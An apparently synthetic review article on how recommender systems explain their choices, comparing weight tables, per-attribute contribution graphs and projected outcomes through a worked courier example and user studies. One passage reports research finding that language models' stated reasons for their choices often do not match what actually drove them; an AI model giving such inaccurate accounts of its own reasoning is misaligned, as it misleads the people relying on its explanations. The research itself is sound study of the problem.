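# Showing Weights, Score Contributions or Projected Outcomes: What User Studies Find About Explaining Automated Recommendations

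## Weights, contributions and projected outcomes in one worked example

Recommender and decision-support systems pick an option for a person (a film, a courier, a driving route, a treatment plan) and often explain the choice. The practice goes back to expert systems, which applied hand-written rules and could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion, though non-experts usually found the printed rules hard to follow. Explanations have since become much more varied. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) sorts those in the research literature into 17 kinds by content, from rule traces to lists of pros and cons.

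A system that scores its options can explain its top choice in three ways. It can list its weights, the numbers that set how much each attribute counts in the score, which are the same for every option. It can graph the contributions, the points that each attribute adds to or takes from one option's score. Or it can state the projected outcomes, which are what the system predicts will happen if the person follows the recommendation, in units such as days, dollars or collisions.

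These formats differ in what they let a person check. Checking means judging whether a recommendation is right for the person concerned, and someone can like or accept a recommendation without checking it. No experiment seems to have compared a bare list of weights with contributions and outcomes shown together, so the evidence comes from studies that made other comparisons. A small example makes that evidence easier to follow.

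### The additive score

The simplest scoring rule is a weighted sum:

S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is how well an option does on attribute i, usually on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. The rule comes from multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision analysis. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) describes the theory in a more general form. Recommender researchers also use the rule, and the review *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023) lists it among its utility functions, with weights that each user can supply.

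The sum assumes that the attributes do not interact, which *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) calls a strong assumption. Fast delivery adds the same number of points whether or not the parcel arrives intact, although most people would see no value in fast delivery if the item arrived broken.

Suppose a system picks a courier using weights of 0.5 for damage risk, 0.3 for price and 0.2 for delivery time. The value for risk is 1 minus ten times the risk. The value for price is 1 minus the price in dollars divided by 100. The value for time falls in a straight line from 1 for one day to 0 for eleven days. Both couriers have a 1% risk of damage. Courier A charges $60 and takes 2 days, while Courier B charges $20 and takes 9 days.

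- Courier A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.75
- Courier B: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.73

The system recommends A, by two hundredths of a point.

### One recommendation in three formats

As a weight table, the explanation looks like this:

| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Damage risk | 0.5 |
| Price | 0.3 |
| Delivery time | 0.2 |

As a contribution graph, with one block for every 0.02 points:

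```
Courier A (total 0.75)
Damage risk    ██████████████████████▌ 0.45
Price          ██████ 0.12
Delivery time  █████████ 0.18

Courier B (total 0.73)
Damage risk    ██████████████████████▌ 0.45
Price          ████████████ 0.24
Delivery time  ██ 0.04
```

(For agents that learn from rewards, researchers draw a close relative of this graph under the name of reward decomposition, with one bar of predicted reward for each kind of reward.)

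An explanation based on projected outcomes would read, "Courier A should deliver your parcel in 2 days for $60. Courier B should deliver it in 9 days for $20. With either courier, there is a 1% chance of damage."

The two couriers are equally safe, so damage risk does not affect the comparison, even though it carries half of all the weight. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2015) states that in every additive model, attributes on which two options are equal "do not count and can be merely ignored". Someone who sees only the weight table, however, will probably conclude that A won because it is the safer courier.

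An attribute separates two couriers by its weight times the difference in their values. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) uses this product to find what drove a choice between two options. For courier A against courier B, it is 0 for damage risk, −0.12 for price and +0.14 for time. Time therefore decides the choice despite having the smallest weight, and damage risk, which has the largest, has no effect. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) makes a similar point about regression formulas, that it is hard to see from the slopes which terms have the largest effect or why the prediction for one case is unusually high.

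The contribution graph does better only because it covers both couriers. If the lower half were removed, the longest remaining bar would be damage risk, and the reader would make the same mistake as with the weights. A contrastive explanation shows the recommended option alongside one or more rejected options. Whether to include this contrast is a separate design choice from the format. The weight table is the same for all options, so only contributions and projected outcomes can be shown with or without the contrast. Nunes and Jannach found that published explanations usually cover only the recommended option.

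The paired outcomes also show that the two options tie on damage, which leaves a choice anyone can consider: whether to pay $40 more to get the parcel a week earlier. They don't show how the system values that trade. Each extra day lowers the score by 0.02 points and each extra dollar by 0.003, so the system values seven days at about $47, slightly more than A's extra charge. A customer who would not pay $40 to save a week is better off with B, regardless of the score.

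Projected outcomes are rarer in the older literature than weights or score contributions. None of the 17 kinds of content in Nunes and Jannach's catalogue is a forecast of what will happen if the user takes the advice. The closest is a predicted rating, which estimates how much the user will like the item. This gap is partly due to their method, because they excluded explanations of simulation results and searched the databases in August 2016.

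### A wrong forecast

Suppose courier A actually takes 4 days, not 2. Its value for time falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the contribution of time from 0.18 to 0.14, and its total from 0.75 to 0.71. B scores 0.73, so the system has recommended the wrong courier by its own standards because of one bad input. If A took 3 days, the two would tie.

The weight table is unchanged, so studying it cannot reveal the error. The contribution graph does contain the error, as a bar of 0.18 that should be 0.14, but nobody has an independent opinion about whether a courier's speed deserves 0.18 points. A reader who also had the weight and the scale could divide 0.18 by 0.2, get 0.9, and work back to 2 days, but this amounts to rebuilding the outcome statement by hand. A customer can dispute "2 days" directly, since anyone who has used courier A before, or who knows about the strike at its depot, can say that it is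 wrong.

This advantage depends on the reader's prior knowledge, since a first-time customer would find 2 days and 4 days equally believable. The outcome statement also doesn't show how much the recommendation depends on the figure. A customer who thinks "more like 4 days" can tell that the forecast is off, but still has to work out whether the difference is enough to change the choice, or have the system recalculate.

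### Four questions for a person who checks

"Is this recommendation right?" bundles together several questions that call for different information. For the courier they come apart as follows.

| Question | Weight table | Contribution graph | Projected outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these my priorities? | Yes, if the scales are known | Only mixed with the option's own values | No |
| Are the inputs and forecasts right? | No | No, because points hide the units | Yes, for a reader with some knowledge of the matter |
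| Does the score follow from them? | No | In part: the bars should add up to the total | No |
| Is another option better for me? | No | Only with the other options' graphs beside it | Only with the other options' outcomes beside them |

These entries follow from the arithmetic and describe what each format makes possible. Experiments are needed to determine whether people make use of these possibilities.

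The weight table is best suited to the question about priorities, but a weight of 0.5 for damage risk means little unless the customer knows what range of risk it covers. The priorities can also be wrong because one is missing. If the customer cares most about evening delivery and the system has no such attribute, none of the three formats will show it, and the customer has to notice the omission without help.

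Few customers will ask whether a fixed formula's score follows from the priorities and inputs, because the weights displayed are the ones used in the calculation. Even with a fixed formula, showing the whole calculation is a poor answer for most people. Belahcene and colleagues grant that the preference model technically contains everything the recommendation is based on, but still consider it unsuitable as an explanation.

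The question is harder when the recommender is a language model, because the priority it gives may not be the one that most affected its choice. Freedman and Toni gave language models thousands of choices between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and asked for the choice and the single most important attribute. They then fitted a regression to the choices to estimate how much each attribute affected them. On new problems, the regression predicted the model's choice about 80% of the time, but the attribute the model gave as most important matched the one with the largest estimated effect only 61% of the time. Freedman and Toni note that the regression is an approximation, and the models were small ones such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B.

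*Self-Interpretability* (2025) avoids part of that difficulty by training known weights into two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The weights these models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices, and further training on accurate reports raised the correlation. So a language model's weight table gives some information about its choices, but it is a report of the weights, whereas the courier system uses the weights in its table to produce its recommendations. Neither study covers the strongest current models.

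The last question is how the recommended option compares with the others. A person can reach a sound answer to this without settling the other questions. For example, someone who sees the projected outcomes for both couriers and prefers the cheap, slow one doesn't need the score.

### How studies measure checking

Experimenters have several measures at their disposal, and each of them touches only some of the four questions.

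In a preference identification task, participants judge which goals an agent prioritizes, and researchers score their answers against the agent's true settings. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) used simulated cars on a highway, trained with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. One car earned 8 points for the right-hand lane, 3 for a lane change and 1 for speed. Participants watched four scenarios with explanations, then judged which goal in each pair the car prioritized.

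That tests whether people can identify the system's priorities. A participant could get a perfect score without learning whether those priorities suit them, and the score would not help with courier A's late parcel. It would also be a strange test for a weight table, because the table already lists the answers.

Experimenters can test whether people act sensibly on advice only if they know which recommendations are right and which are wrong. They can then count how often people accept right recommendations, reject wrong ones, accept wrong ones (over-reliance) and reject right ones (under-reliance). Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. In 20 of them, participants decided alone, saw the advice, and then decided again.

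The customer's first decision matters because studies define over-reliance differently. For example, two customers might both choose courier A when A actually needs 4 days. One leaned towards B at first and switched to A because of the system's advice, while the other had wanted A all along. Under the broader definition, which is used here, both over-relied because they accepted a wrong recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which the person's first decision must be right and the advice must turn it wrong, so only the first customer counts. The narrower definition isolates the harm done by the advice, while the broader one also includes people who failed to notice an error they shared with the system. Rates from studies that use different definitions are not comparable.

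Accuracy alone is a weak measure of whether people rely on a system appropriately. If a system is right nine times in ten, a person who accepts every recommendation will also be right nine times in ten but will catch none of the errors. Raees and Papangelis chose 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and accuracy was still the most common objective measure, used in 16 of them, while 13 reported over-reliance. Acceptance rate has the same weakness to a greater degree, because it ignores whether the advice was right. *Less or More* (2025), a study of very short explanations for small devices, defines it as the percentage of tasks in which the participant took the AI's recommendation. An explanation that is merely persuasive will raise that percentage for good and bad advice alike.

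Experimenters cannot always know which recommendation is right for a participant. *Concentrating on the Impact* (2023) describes a way to test explanations in such cases, using recipes and apartments. Participants first rated how likely they were to choose an item based only on an explanation of either its consequences or its content. Later, they rated the same item from a complete description, unaware that they had seen it before. A large gap between the two ratings suggests that the explanation oversold or undersold the item.

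Workload is the mental effort that a task takes. Researchers measure it by questionnaire (often NASA-TLX, a set of six rating scales), by time, or by how well people do a second task at the same time. The survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) lists mental demand, workload, frustration and task difficulty as separate self-reports, so two studies that both report a lighter burden may have measured different things. Time is especially hard to interpret, because a customer who picks a courier in five seconds may have had a very clear explanation or may have ignored it.

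### Why satisfaction is no substitute

Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure, because participants only have to rate their agreement with a statement such as "I'm satisfied with the AI model's explanation of the recommendation". But a high rating is poor evidence that they checked the explanation. In the courier example, "Your parcel should arrive in 2 days" is just as clear, brief and pleasant to read when the true figure is 4, so readers who don't already suspect the error have no reason to rate it lower.

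*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) is the most direct recent test. The researchers asked 189 people to choose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should start to draw Social Security, the public pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each. A third saw only those ages. Another third also got an empty explanation, such as that filing at 70 brings this individual the most in the long run. The rest got a useful one, such as that this person has a long lifespan and should file later for higher monthly payments.

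In a test without help, the group given useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for the group given empty explanations and 2.87 for the group given none. But the groups given useful and empty explanations were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

The result has limitations. The equivalence was barely significant (p = 0.048), and useful explanations had a significant advantage over none in the bonus money participants earned but not in their errors. Satisfaction with the practice session, as opposed to the agent, did correlate with lower error (−0.39), apparently because people who do well enjoy themselves more. Finally, the participants were learning a rule, not judging a finished recommendation.

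Still, other designs gave similar results. In the first of Amitai and colleagues' highway studies, people who saw plain clips of the cars with no explanation got 31% of the preference questions right, while those who saw outcome videos together with reward bars got 64%. Mean satisfaction was 5.4 out of 7 with the plain clips and 5.29 with the videos and bars, and no groups in the study differed significantly in satisfaction. With 27 people in each of these two groups, the study could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the doubling in accuracy.

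People can prefer the less useful explanation. *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024) reports that participants thought explanations based on similarity to items they had consumed before were the most effective, but explanations based on content or context did better on the objective measure. In the user study in *ACTER* (2024), people preferred explanations that gave alternative sequences of actions for a learning agent, but these explanations did not make them better at diagnosing and correcting the agent's failures.

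Ratings and performance sometimes rise together, but confirming this requires measuring performance as well as collecting ratings. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that people who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), believed they understood it better, and gave more correct answers (74% against 68%).

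## Tables of weights and what readers can check with them

### Where the weights come from

The weights in a table can come from the user, the system's designer or data, and the source affects what readers can learn from them. Users who entered their own weights can check only that the system recorded them correctly and that the weights still seem right. Readers can compare a designer's weights with their own priorities. Weights fitted to data are harder to interpret because they summarize a pattern in past cases and may not reflect anyone's priorities.

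Analysts can get weights from users in several ways. With direct importance weights, users give their most important attribute 100 points and rate the others against it. With swing weights, they imagine an option that is worst on every attribute, pick the attribute they would most like to raise to its best level, and rate the other improvements against that one. With trade-off methods, they say how much of one attribute they would give up to gain some of another.

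Some designers now have a language model draft the weights. *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model reads customer reviews, proposes criteria and compares them two at a time to produce weights, which the user can then adjust. These comparisons often conflict. If price counts twice as much as speed and speed three times as much as color, price should count six times as much as color, but only 57.3% of the model's sets of comparisons were consistent enough for the weighting method. General-purpose weights also cannot suit every buyer. A head of procurement whom the researchers interviewed said that color accuracy is key when buying printers for a design team, while a finance department cares more about double-sided printing speed.

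People's priorities seem to differ enough to make the comparison worthwhile. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) tested this with rejected credit applications and lists of changes that would have got them accepted. The researchers first fitted a set of weights to each participant's choices. In a second session, 41 returning participants saw 34 rejections, each with two lists of changes. One list kept the unweighted size of the changes small, and the other used the participant's own fitted weights. Participants picked the personalized list 80.2% of the time on average. When the weights were the same for everyone, most participants agreed with the resulting list only 40–60% of the time. Participants chose between lists of changes, so the study didn't test whether they would recognize their own weights in a table.

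### The scale behind a weight

Readers can compare priorities only if they know what scale each weight applies to. In the courier example, delivery time has a weight of 0.2 on a scale from 1 day (best) to 11 days (worst). A designer might extend that scale to 21 days, perhaps to include slower couriers, without changing the weights.

| | Scale of 1 to 11 days | Scale of 1 to 21 days |
|---|---|---|
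| Weight of delivery time | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value for time, courier A (2 days) | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Value for time, courier B (9 days) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total, courier A | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Total, courier B | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The system now recommends B, although the weight table is identical. Each day of delivery time used to lower a courier's score by 0.02 points and now lowers it by 0.01, so saving a week is worth about $23 instead of $47. Courier A charges $40 extra to deliver a week sooner.

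To keep the old trade-offs, the designer would have to double the weight of time when doubling its range. The weights would then be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, or 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33 when rescaled to add up to 1. Courier A then wins as before, by 0.792 to 0.775. A reader who compared this table with the original would think that speed had become more important and safety less, although the trade-offs are exactly the same.

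Printing the ends of each scale beside the weight would help, but readers would still have to do some arithmetic. They wouldn't have to if they were given an exchange rate, such as "one day counts as much as $6.67". That rate is the same in the original system and the properly adjusted one, but it drops to $3.33 in the system that changed its recommendation. A customer can agree or disagree with the rate without knowing anything about scales.

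### Do people adjust weights to the range?

Decision analysts have tested for decades whether people make this adjustment when they set weights themselves. One measure, the range sensitivity index, is 1 if people adjust a weight as much as the theory requires and 0 if they don't adjust it.

*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) reported that people adjusted their weights too little when attribute ranges changed, with both methods it tested. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods in two experiments. Direct importance weights did not respond to the range, while swing and trade-off weights responded less than they should have. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the index values from that work as 0.12 for direct importance weights,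 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight in the analytic hierarchy process*, also found direct ratings significantly less sensitive than swing and trade-off weights.

The most likely reason is that people already have a range in mind. When someone says that price matters a lot, they are probably thinking of the prices they normally see, not the three on the screen. One series of six experiments that Monat reviews is consistent with this. Five found no sensitivity to range, and the sixth used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants could not connect to anything they knew. But a 1990 experiment with apartment rents found that people did adjust to the range, and the 1993 paper found that weights based on people's own intuitive range were no better than the others.

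These participants all set weights themselves, which is a different task from reading someone else's. Still, people who ignore the range when they set a weight seem unlikely to ask about it when they read one. For example, a customer who feels that time is "about a fifth of what matters" would accept the courier table whichever scale it used.

Monat shows how the range of a scale can distort a ranking, using three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. If the price scale covers only the $200 between the cheapest and most expensive cars, the cheapest scores 7.0 and the most expensive 0.3, although the most expensive is better on everything else. With a price scale from $12,000 to $20,000 and similar weights, the most expensive car wins with 6.07 against 3.90.

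Monat's remedy is to ask people for prices they would call excellent and terrible, use those as the ends of the scale, and leave their importance weights alone. When 42 students and staff at his institute tried this on a similar set of cars, all ranked the middle car above the cheapest, which was only $100 cheaper and no better on any other attribute. With swing weights and narrow scales, 6 of the 42 ranked the cheapest car above the middle one. However, Monat chose cases where he expected narrow scales to fail, and he relied on his own judgment of which ranking was right. Many decision analysts would still prefer swing weights. With either method, readers can't interpret a table of weights unless they know the ends of its scales.

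### Weight times spread

A reader can know every scale and still not know which attributes separate the options, as the couriers' tie on damage risk showed. A simple fix is to multiply each weight by the attribute's spread, which is the highest value among the options minus the lowest. In *Client Exits*, Jansen (2026) built this into a prototype chat program. When a user asks a question such as where to spend the summer holiday, a fine-tuned language model lists options and criteria. It gives each criterion an importance and scores how well each option meets it. The program then ranks the criteria by importance times spread and draws a bar for each. In the holiday example, flight duration and closeness to central Europe rank highest.

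For couriers A and B, time has the largest product at 0.14, followed by price at 0.12 and damage risk at 0. The method also works when the scales change. If the designer stretches the time scale without changing the weights, the product for time falls to 0.07 and price ranks first, which matches the change in the recommendation. If the designer also adjusts the weights correctly, all the products shrink by the same factor and their order stays the same.

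Jansen states that the ranking does not establish which criterion decided the winner. Adding a third courier shows why. Courier C has an 8% risk of damage, charges $30 and takes 8 days. It scores 0.37, too low to win. But its value for damage risk is 0.2, against 0.9 for the others, so the spread on that attribute rises from 0 to 0.7, and the product of weight and spread rises from 0 to 0.35. Damage risk now ranks first, far above time at 0.14, even though A still beats B solely because of delivery time.

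The products of weight and spread also have no sign. Price and time have similar products in the two-courier case, and they don't show that price favored B and time favored A. The weighted differences between A and B do show this, but they cover only that pair. Weight times spread is better understood as a summary of the whole set of options, useful to someone deciding which attributes to consider.

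No human readers took part in the prototype's evaluation. A language model acting as judge compared the answers, not the charts, and preferred those from the version trained to call up these displays in 66 of 100 comparisons. The prototype's language model also makes up the importance and support numbers as part of its answer. Jansen notes that the charts show the structure of that generated analysis, not the computations that produced it.

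### Showing people a model's coefficients

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest test of whether people benefit from seeing a model's weights, with four experiments and 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The weights were regression coefficients, which are given in each attribute's own units, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and so avoid the problem of hidden scales.

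In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, all but one group with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment, and those with a model saw the same prediction. Half of those with a model also saw its coefficients, and the other half saw it as a black box. Depending on their group, the model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight. Participants practiced on ten apartments, seeing the true price of each, and then went through twelve more. For each of the twelve, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

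People who saw the two coefficients guessed the model's prediction much more accurately than the other groups. Their advantage, converted from the reported test statistics, was about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 1.0 in a second, which divided the prices by ten and recruited 750 new people. People who saw eight coefficients guessed the prediction less accurately than the other groups, and their own price estimates were the least accurate.

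Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw two coefficients stayed no closer to the model's predictions than those who saw the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5), in an experiment large enough to have a good chance of detecting a $50,000 difference. The model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it. The people who saw two coefficients reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared in the second experiment.

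The last two apartments tested whether people could notice a large error. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and gave no weight to the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high. The researchers had used the coefficients to design this case, and a reader could have used them to spot the error. Yet people who could see the coefficients corrected the prediction less than those who could not. The difference was small in the first experiment (about 0.2 standard deviations) and somewhat larger in the second (about 0.3). The other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a real sale price. People with no model estimated that price most accurately, and those who saw coefficients estimated it least accurately.

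Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In their third experiment, they asked 1,000 people to estimate the price of every apartment before introducing the model, and showing the coefficients no longer did harm. This fits their theory because people who have already priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms have had a chance to notice how odd it is. But the harm in the first two experiments may have had another cause. People in those experiments gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who knew the coefficients had guessed higher, and seeing that guess may have raised their estimate.

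The 800 participants in the fourth experiment did not make that guess, and some, chosen at random, saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, seeing the coefficients made people correct the model less, by about 0.36 standard deviations, but it had no significant effect on those who saw the message. This makes distraction the more likely explanation, although showing such a message requires a system that can detect unusual cases.

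These results count against the idea that people will find a model's errors if they can see how it works. They are less informative about priorities, because participants were estimating a market price and did not have to judge whether the model's priorities matched their own. Fitted coefficients would be a poor guide to priorities. For example, the eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to account for its overlap with the number of bedrooms, and the researchers mention that some participants may have taken this for a mistake. The experiments compared coefficients only with no explanation, not with contribution graphs or projected outcomes.

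### An admissions algorithm explained to non-experts

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found more encouraging results, but with a different display and a different test. Its 199 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, tried to understand a linear model that graded applicants to a master's program on a four-point scale from strong reject to strong accept. Each applicant had fifteen attributes.

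The main display, which the researchers call a "white-box" explanation, was a bar showing how one applicant's weighted attributes added up to the decision, with the boundaries between grades marked on it. It was therefore a contribution graph, not a weight table. Black-box screens showed applicants and decisions without the bar. Each kind had a static version, in which people browsed fixed profiles, and an interactive version, in which they could change an applicant's attributes and see the resulting decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

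Participants then took a twelve-question quiz in which they predicted decisions and the effects of changes. Some questions were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that nobody could answer from general knowledge about admissions. The averages below are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| Screen | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent | Self-rated understanding (1–7) |
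|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Black box, static | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Contribution bar, static | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Black box, interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Contribution bar, interactive | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 |

On average, people who saw the static bar answered 1.3 more questions correctly than people who saw the list of attributes. The bar's advantage over the black-box screens is less certain. Cheng and colleagues report an advantage of 1.09 questions, but that figure matches the table only if the control group counts as part of the static black-box group. In a direct comparison with the black-box screens, people who saw the bar answered about 0.8 more questions correctly in the static version and 0.6 more in the interactive one. Letting people change the inputs helped more, even when they could not see how the model worked, but it took several minutes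 longer.

People with the static bar scored somewhat better than those with the static black box but rated their own understanding no higher. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the bar made people aware of how complicated the model was. The quiz had no questions about whether a decision was wrong or unfair, so its results show only that people learned to predict the algorithm, much as the apartment hunters with two coefficients did.

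Trust did not differ among the five groups. This may be because several participants objected in their comments to a machine deciding admissions at all, however well they understood it. One participant did object to the machine's priorities, complaining of the hidden attributes that "the mystery variables have a lot of weight".

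## Graphs of each factor's contribution to the score

Cheng and colleagues drew a bar for each applicant that showed how fifteen attributes added up to one admissions decision. Anyone who draws such a bar has to choose where each part starts, and that choice can change which factor looks largest. The same recommendation can therefore have several different graphs, all arithmetically correct.

### Where the bars start

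In the courier example, each bar is a weight times a value, wᵢvᵢ. A value of 0 is the worst end of a scale, so courier A's bars show how many more points it earns than an imaginary courier that is worst on every factor, with a 10% risk of damage, a $100 price and an eleven-day delivery time.

The length of each bar therefore depends on how bad the imaginary courier is. When the designer stretches the time scale to 21 days and doubles the weight to keep the trade-offs the same, courier A's bar for time grows from 0.18 to 0.38, and courier B's from 0.04 to 0.24. The gap between the two bars is still 0.14, but delivery time looks like a much bigger part of A's score.

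Many tools instead measure each contribution from an average. The bar for attribute i then shows wᵢ(vᵢ − v̄ᵢ), where v̄ᵢ is the attribute's average value in some reference group. A positive bar means the option is better than average on that attribute, and the bars add up to the difference between the option's score and the average score.

Shapley values, a method from game theory that the software package SHAP applies to predictions, reduce to this formula in simple cases. The calculation starts from the average score, the best guess when nothing is known about the option. It then reveals the attributes one at a time and records how much the expected score changes each time. It repeats this for every order and averages the changes for each attribute. In a weighted sum with independent attributes, revealing attribute i always replaces wᵢv̄ᵢ with wᵢvᵢ, so every order gives the same answer,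 wᵢ(vᵢ − v̄ᵢ). But if fast couriers tend to be expensive, learning that a courier is fast also changes the expected price, so the order matters.

The designer still has to pick the reference group. This table shows courier A's bars with four different starting points. Courier C is cheap but has an 8% risk of damage.

| Courier A measured from | Damage risk | Price | Delivery time | Total (rounded separately) |
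|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst value on every scale | +0.45 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.75 |
| The average of A and B | 0 | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| The average of A, B and C | +0.12 | −0.07 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Courier B | 0 | −0.12 | +0.14 | +0.02 |

Adding courier C to the average makes damage risk the longest bar again, even though A and B are equally safe. That graph would mislead a customer who has already ruled out C.

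Software can also reduce the bars to one figure per attribute for the whole system. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) describes the usual method, which averages the size of an attribute's bars over all the training data, ignoring plus and minus signs, and ranks the attributes by the result. For the three couriers, this gives 0.16 for damage risk, 0.06 for time and 0.05 for price. Such a list looks like a weight table, but its figures also depend on how much the options vary. It can also hide large effects on a few people, because an attribute that lowers the scores of a small group of applicants by many points and makes no difference to anyone else will have a low average. *Summarize with Caution* warns that relying on averages may be especially problematic when checking fairness.

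### Difference bars

With only two options, a designer can avoid the problem by graphing the difference between them on each factor. Each bar is then wᵢ(vᵢᴬ − vᵢᴮ), where A and B are the two couriers. Any shared baseline v̄ᵢ cancels when wᵢ(vᵢᴮ − v̄ᵢ) is subtracted from wᵢ(vᵢᴬ − v̄ᵢ).

```
Courier A minus courier B (total +0.02)
Damage risk          |          0
Price          ██████|         −0.12
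Delivery time        |███████  +0.14
```

This graph shows most clearly why A beat B. It also shows how close the decision was, which is hard to see when two long stacks of bars end at 0.75 and 0.73.

However, difference bars leave out whatever the options have in common. If both couriers had an 8% risk of damage, the bar for damage risk would still be 0, and the customer would see no reason in the graph to look for a third courier. In the original graph, both bars for damage risk would shrink from 0.45 to 0.10.

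### Reward decomposition

Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, also choose actions by score. The score Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent predicts if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual, with later rewards counting for less. This single number doesn't show whether a car in a racing game swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid a crash.

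In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed training agents to make a separate prediction for each kind of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the kinds of reward c

For a simulated moon lander, the kinds of reward include penalties for crashing and for using fuel, and a bonus for landing safely. The agent still picks the action with the highest total, and a graph can show one bar per kind of reward for each action. Subtracting one action's bars from another's gives difference bars, as with the couriers.

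These bars show contributions, because they add up to the score that the agent uses to choose, but each bar is also a forecast of how much reward of one kind the agent will collect. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts reward decomposition among the methods that explain an action by its expected outcomes. The results of experiments with reward bars therefore can't be credited to contributions alone.

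The bars are hard to read as forecasts, though. Suppose that falling off a cliff loses 10 points and each step into the future reduces the value of a reward by 1%, as in one of Juozapaitis and colleagues' test worlds. A bar of −1 could mean a 10% chance of falling on the next step or a certain fall about 230 steps from now. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, object to predicted totals for this reason. They propose explaining each action by a sequence of expected future outcomes, which shows when each outcome is expected.

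The training method can also make the forecasts wrong. An older method, HRA, trains each prediction as if the agent were going to pursue only that kind of reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid containing cliffs, gold and treasure. The agent reached the square directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. Its bars showed that it predicted extra gold for walking into the wall, because that left time to collect gold elsewhere, while stepping up to the treasure would end the game. The prediction was wrong because the agent never went to get the gold.

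HRA's bars thus accurately showed what each factor contributed to the score behind the agent's choice, but they predicted rewards that the agent was not going to collect. To fix this, Juozapaitis and colleagues train every prediction on the action that is best for the total. They proved that this leads to correct bars for agents that store their predictions in a table, and a neural network version came very close to the correct values in the grid.

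### The fewest reasons that outweigh the drawbacks

When an agent has many kinds of reward, the graph has more bars than most people want to read. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018), Erwig, Fern and colleagues suggested showing only a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages.

In one example, an agent collects fruit on a grid while avoiding lightning. There are nine kinds of reward, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one situation, moving right had total disadvantages of 0.20 compared with moving up. The three largest advantages, all from fruit, added up to 0.22, so they were enough to explain why the agent moved right instead of up. Moving right also had disadvantages of about 0.12 compared with moving left, but the advantage from a single fruit, 0.14, outweighed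 them. In the vast majority of comparisons, one kind of reward was enough to explain the choice.

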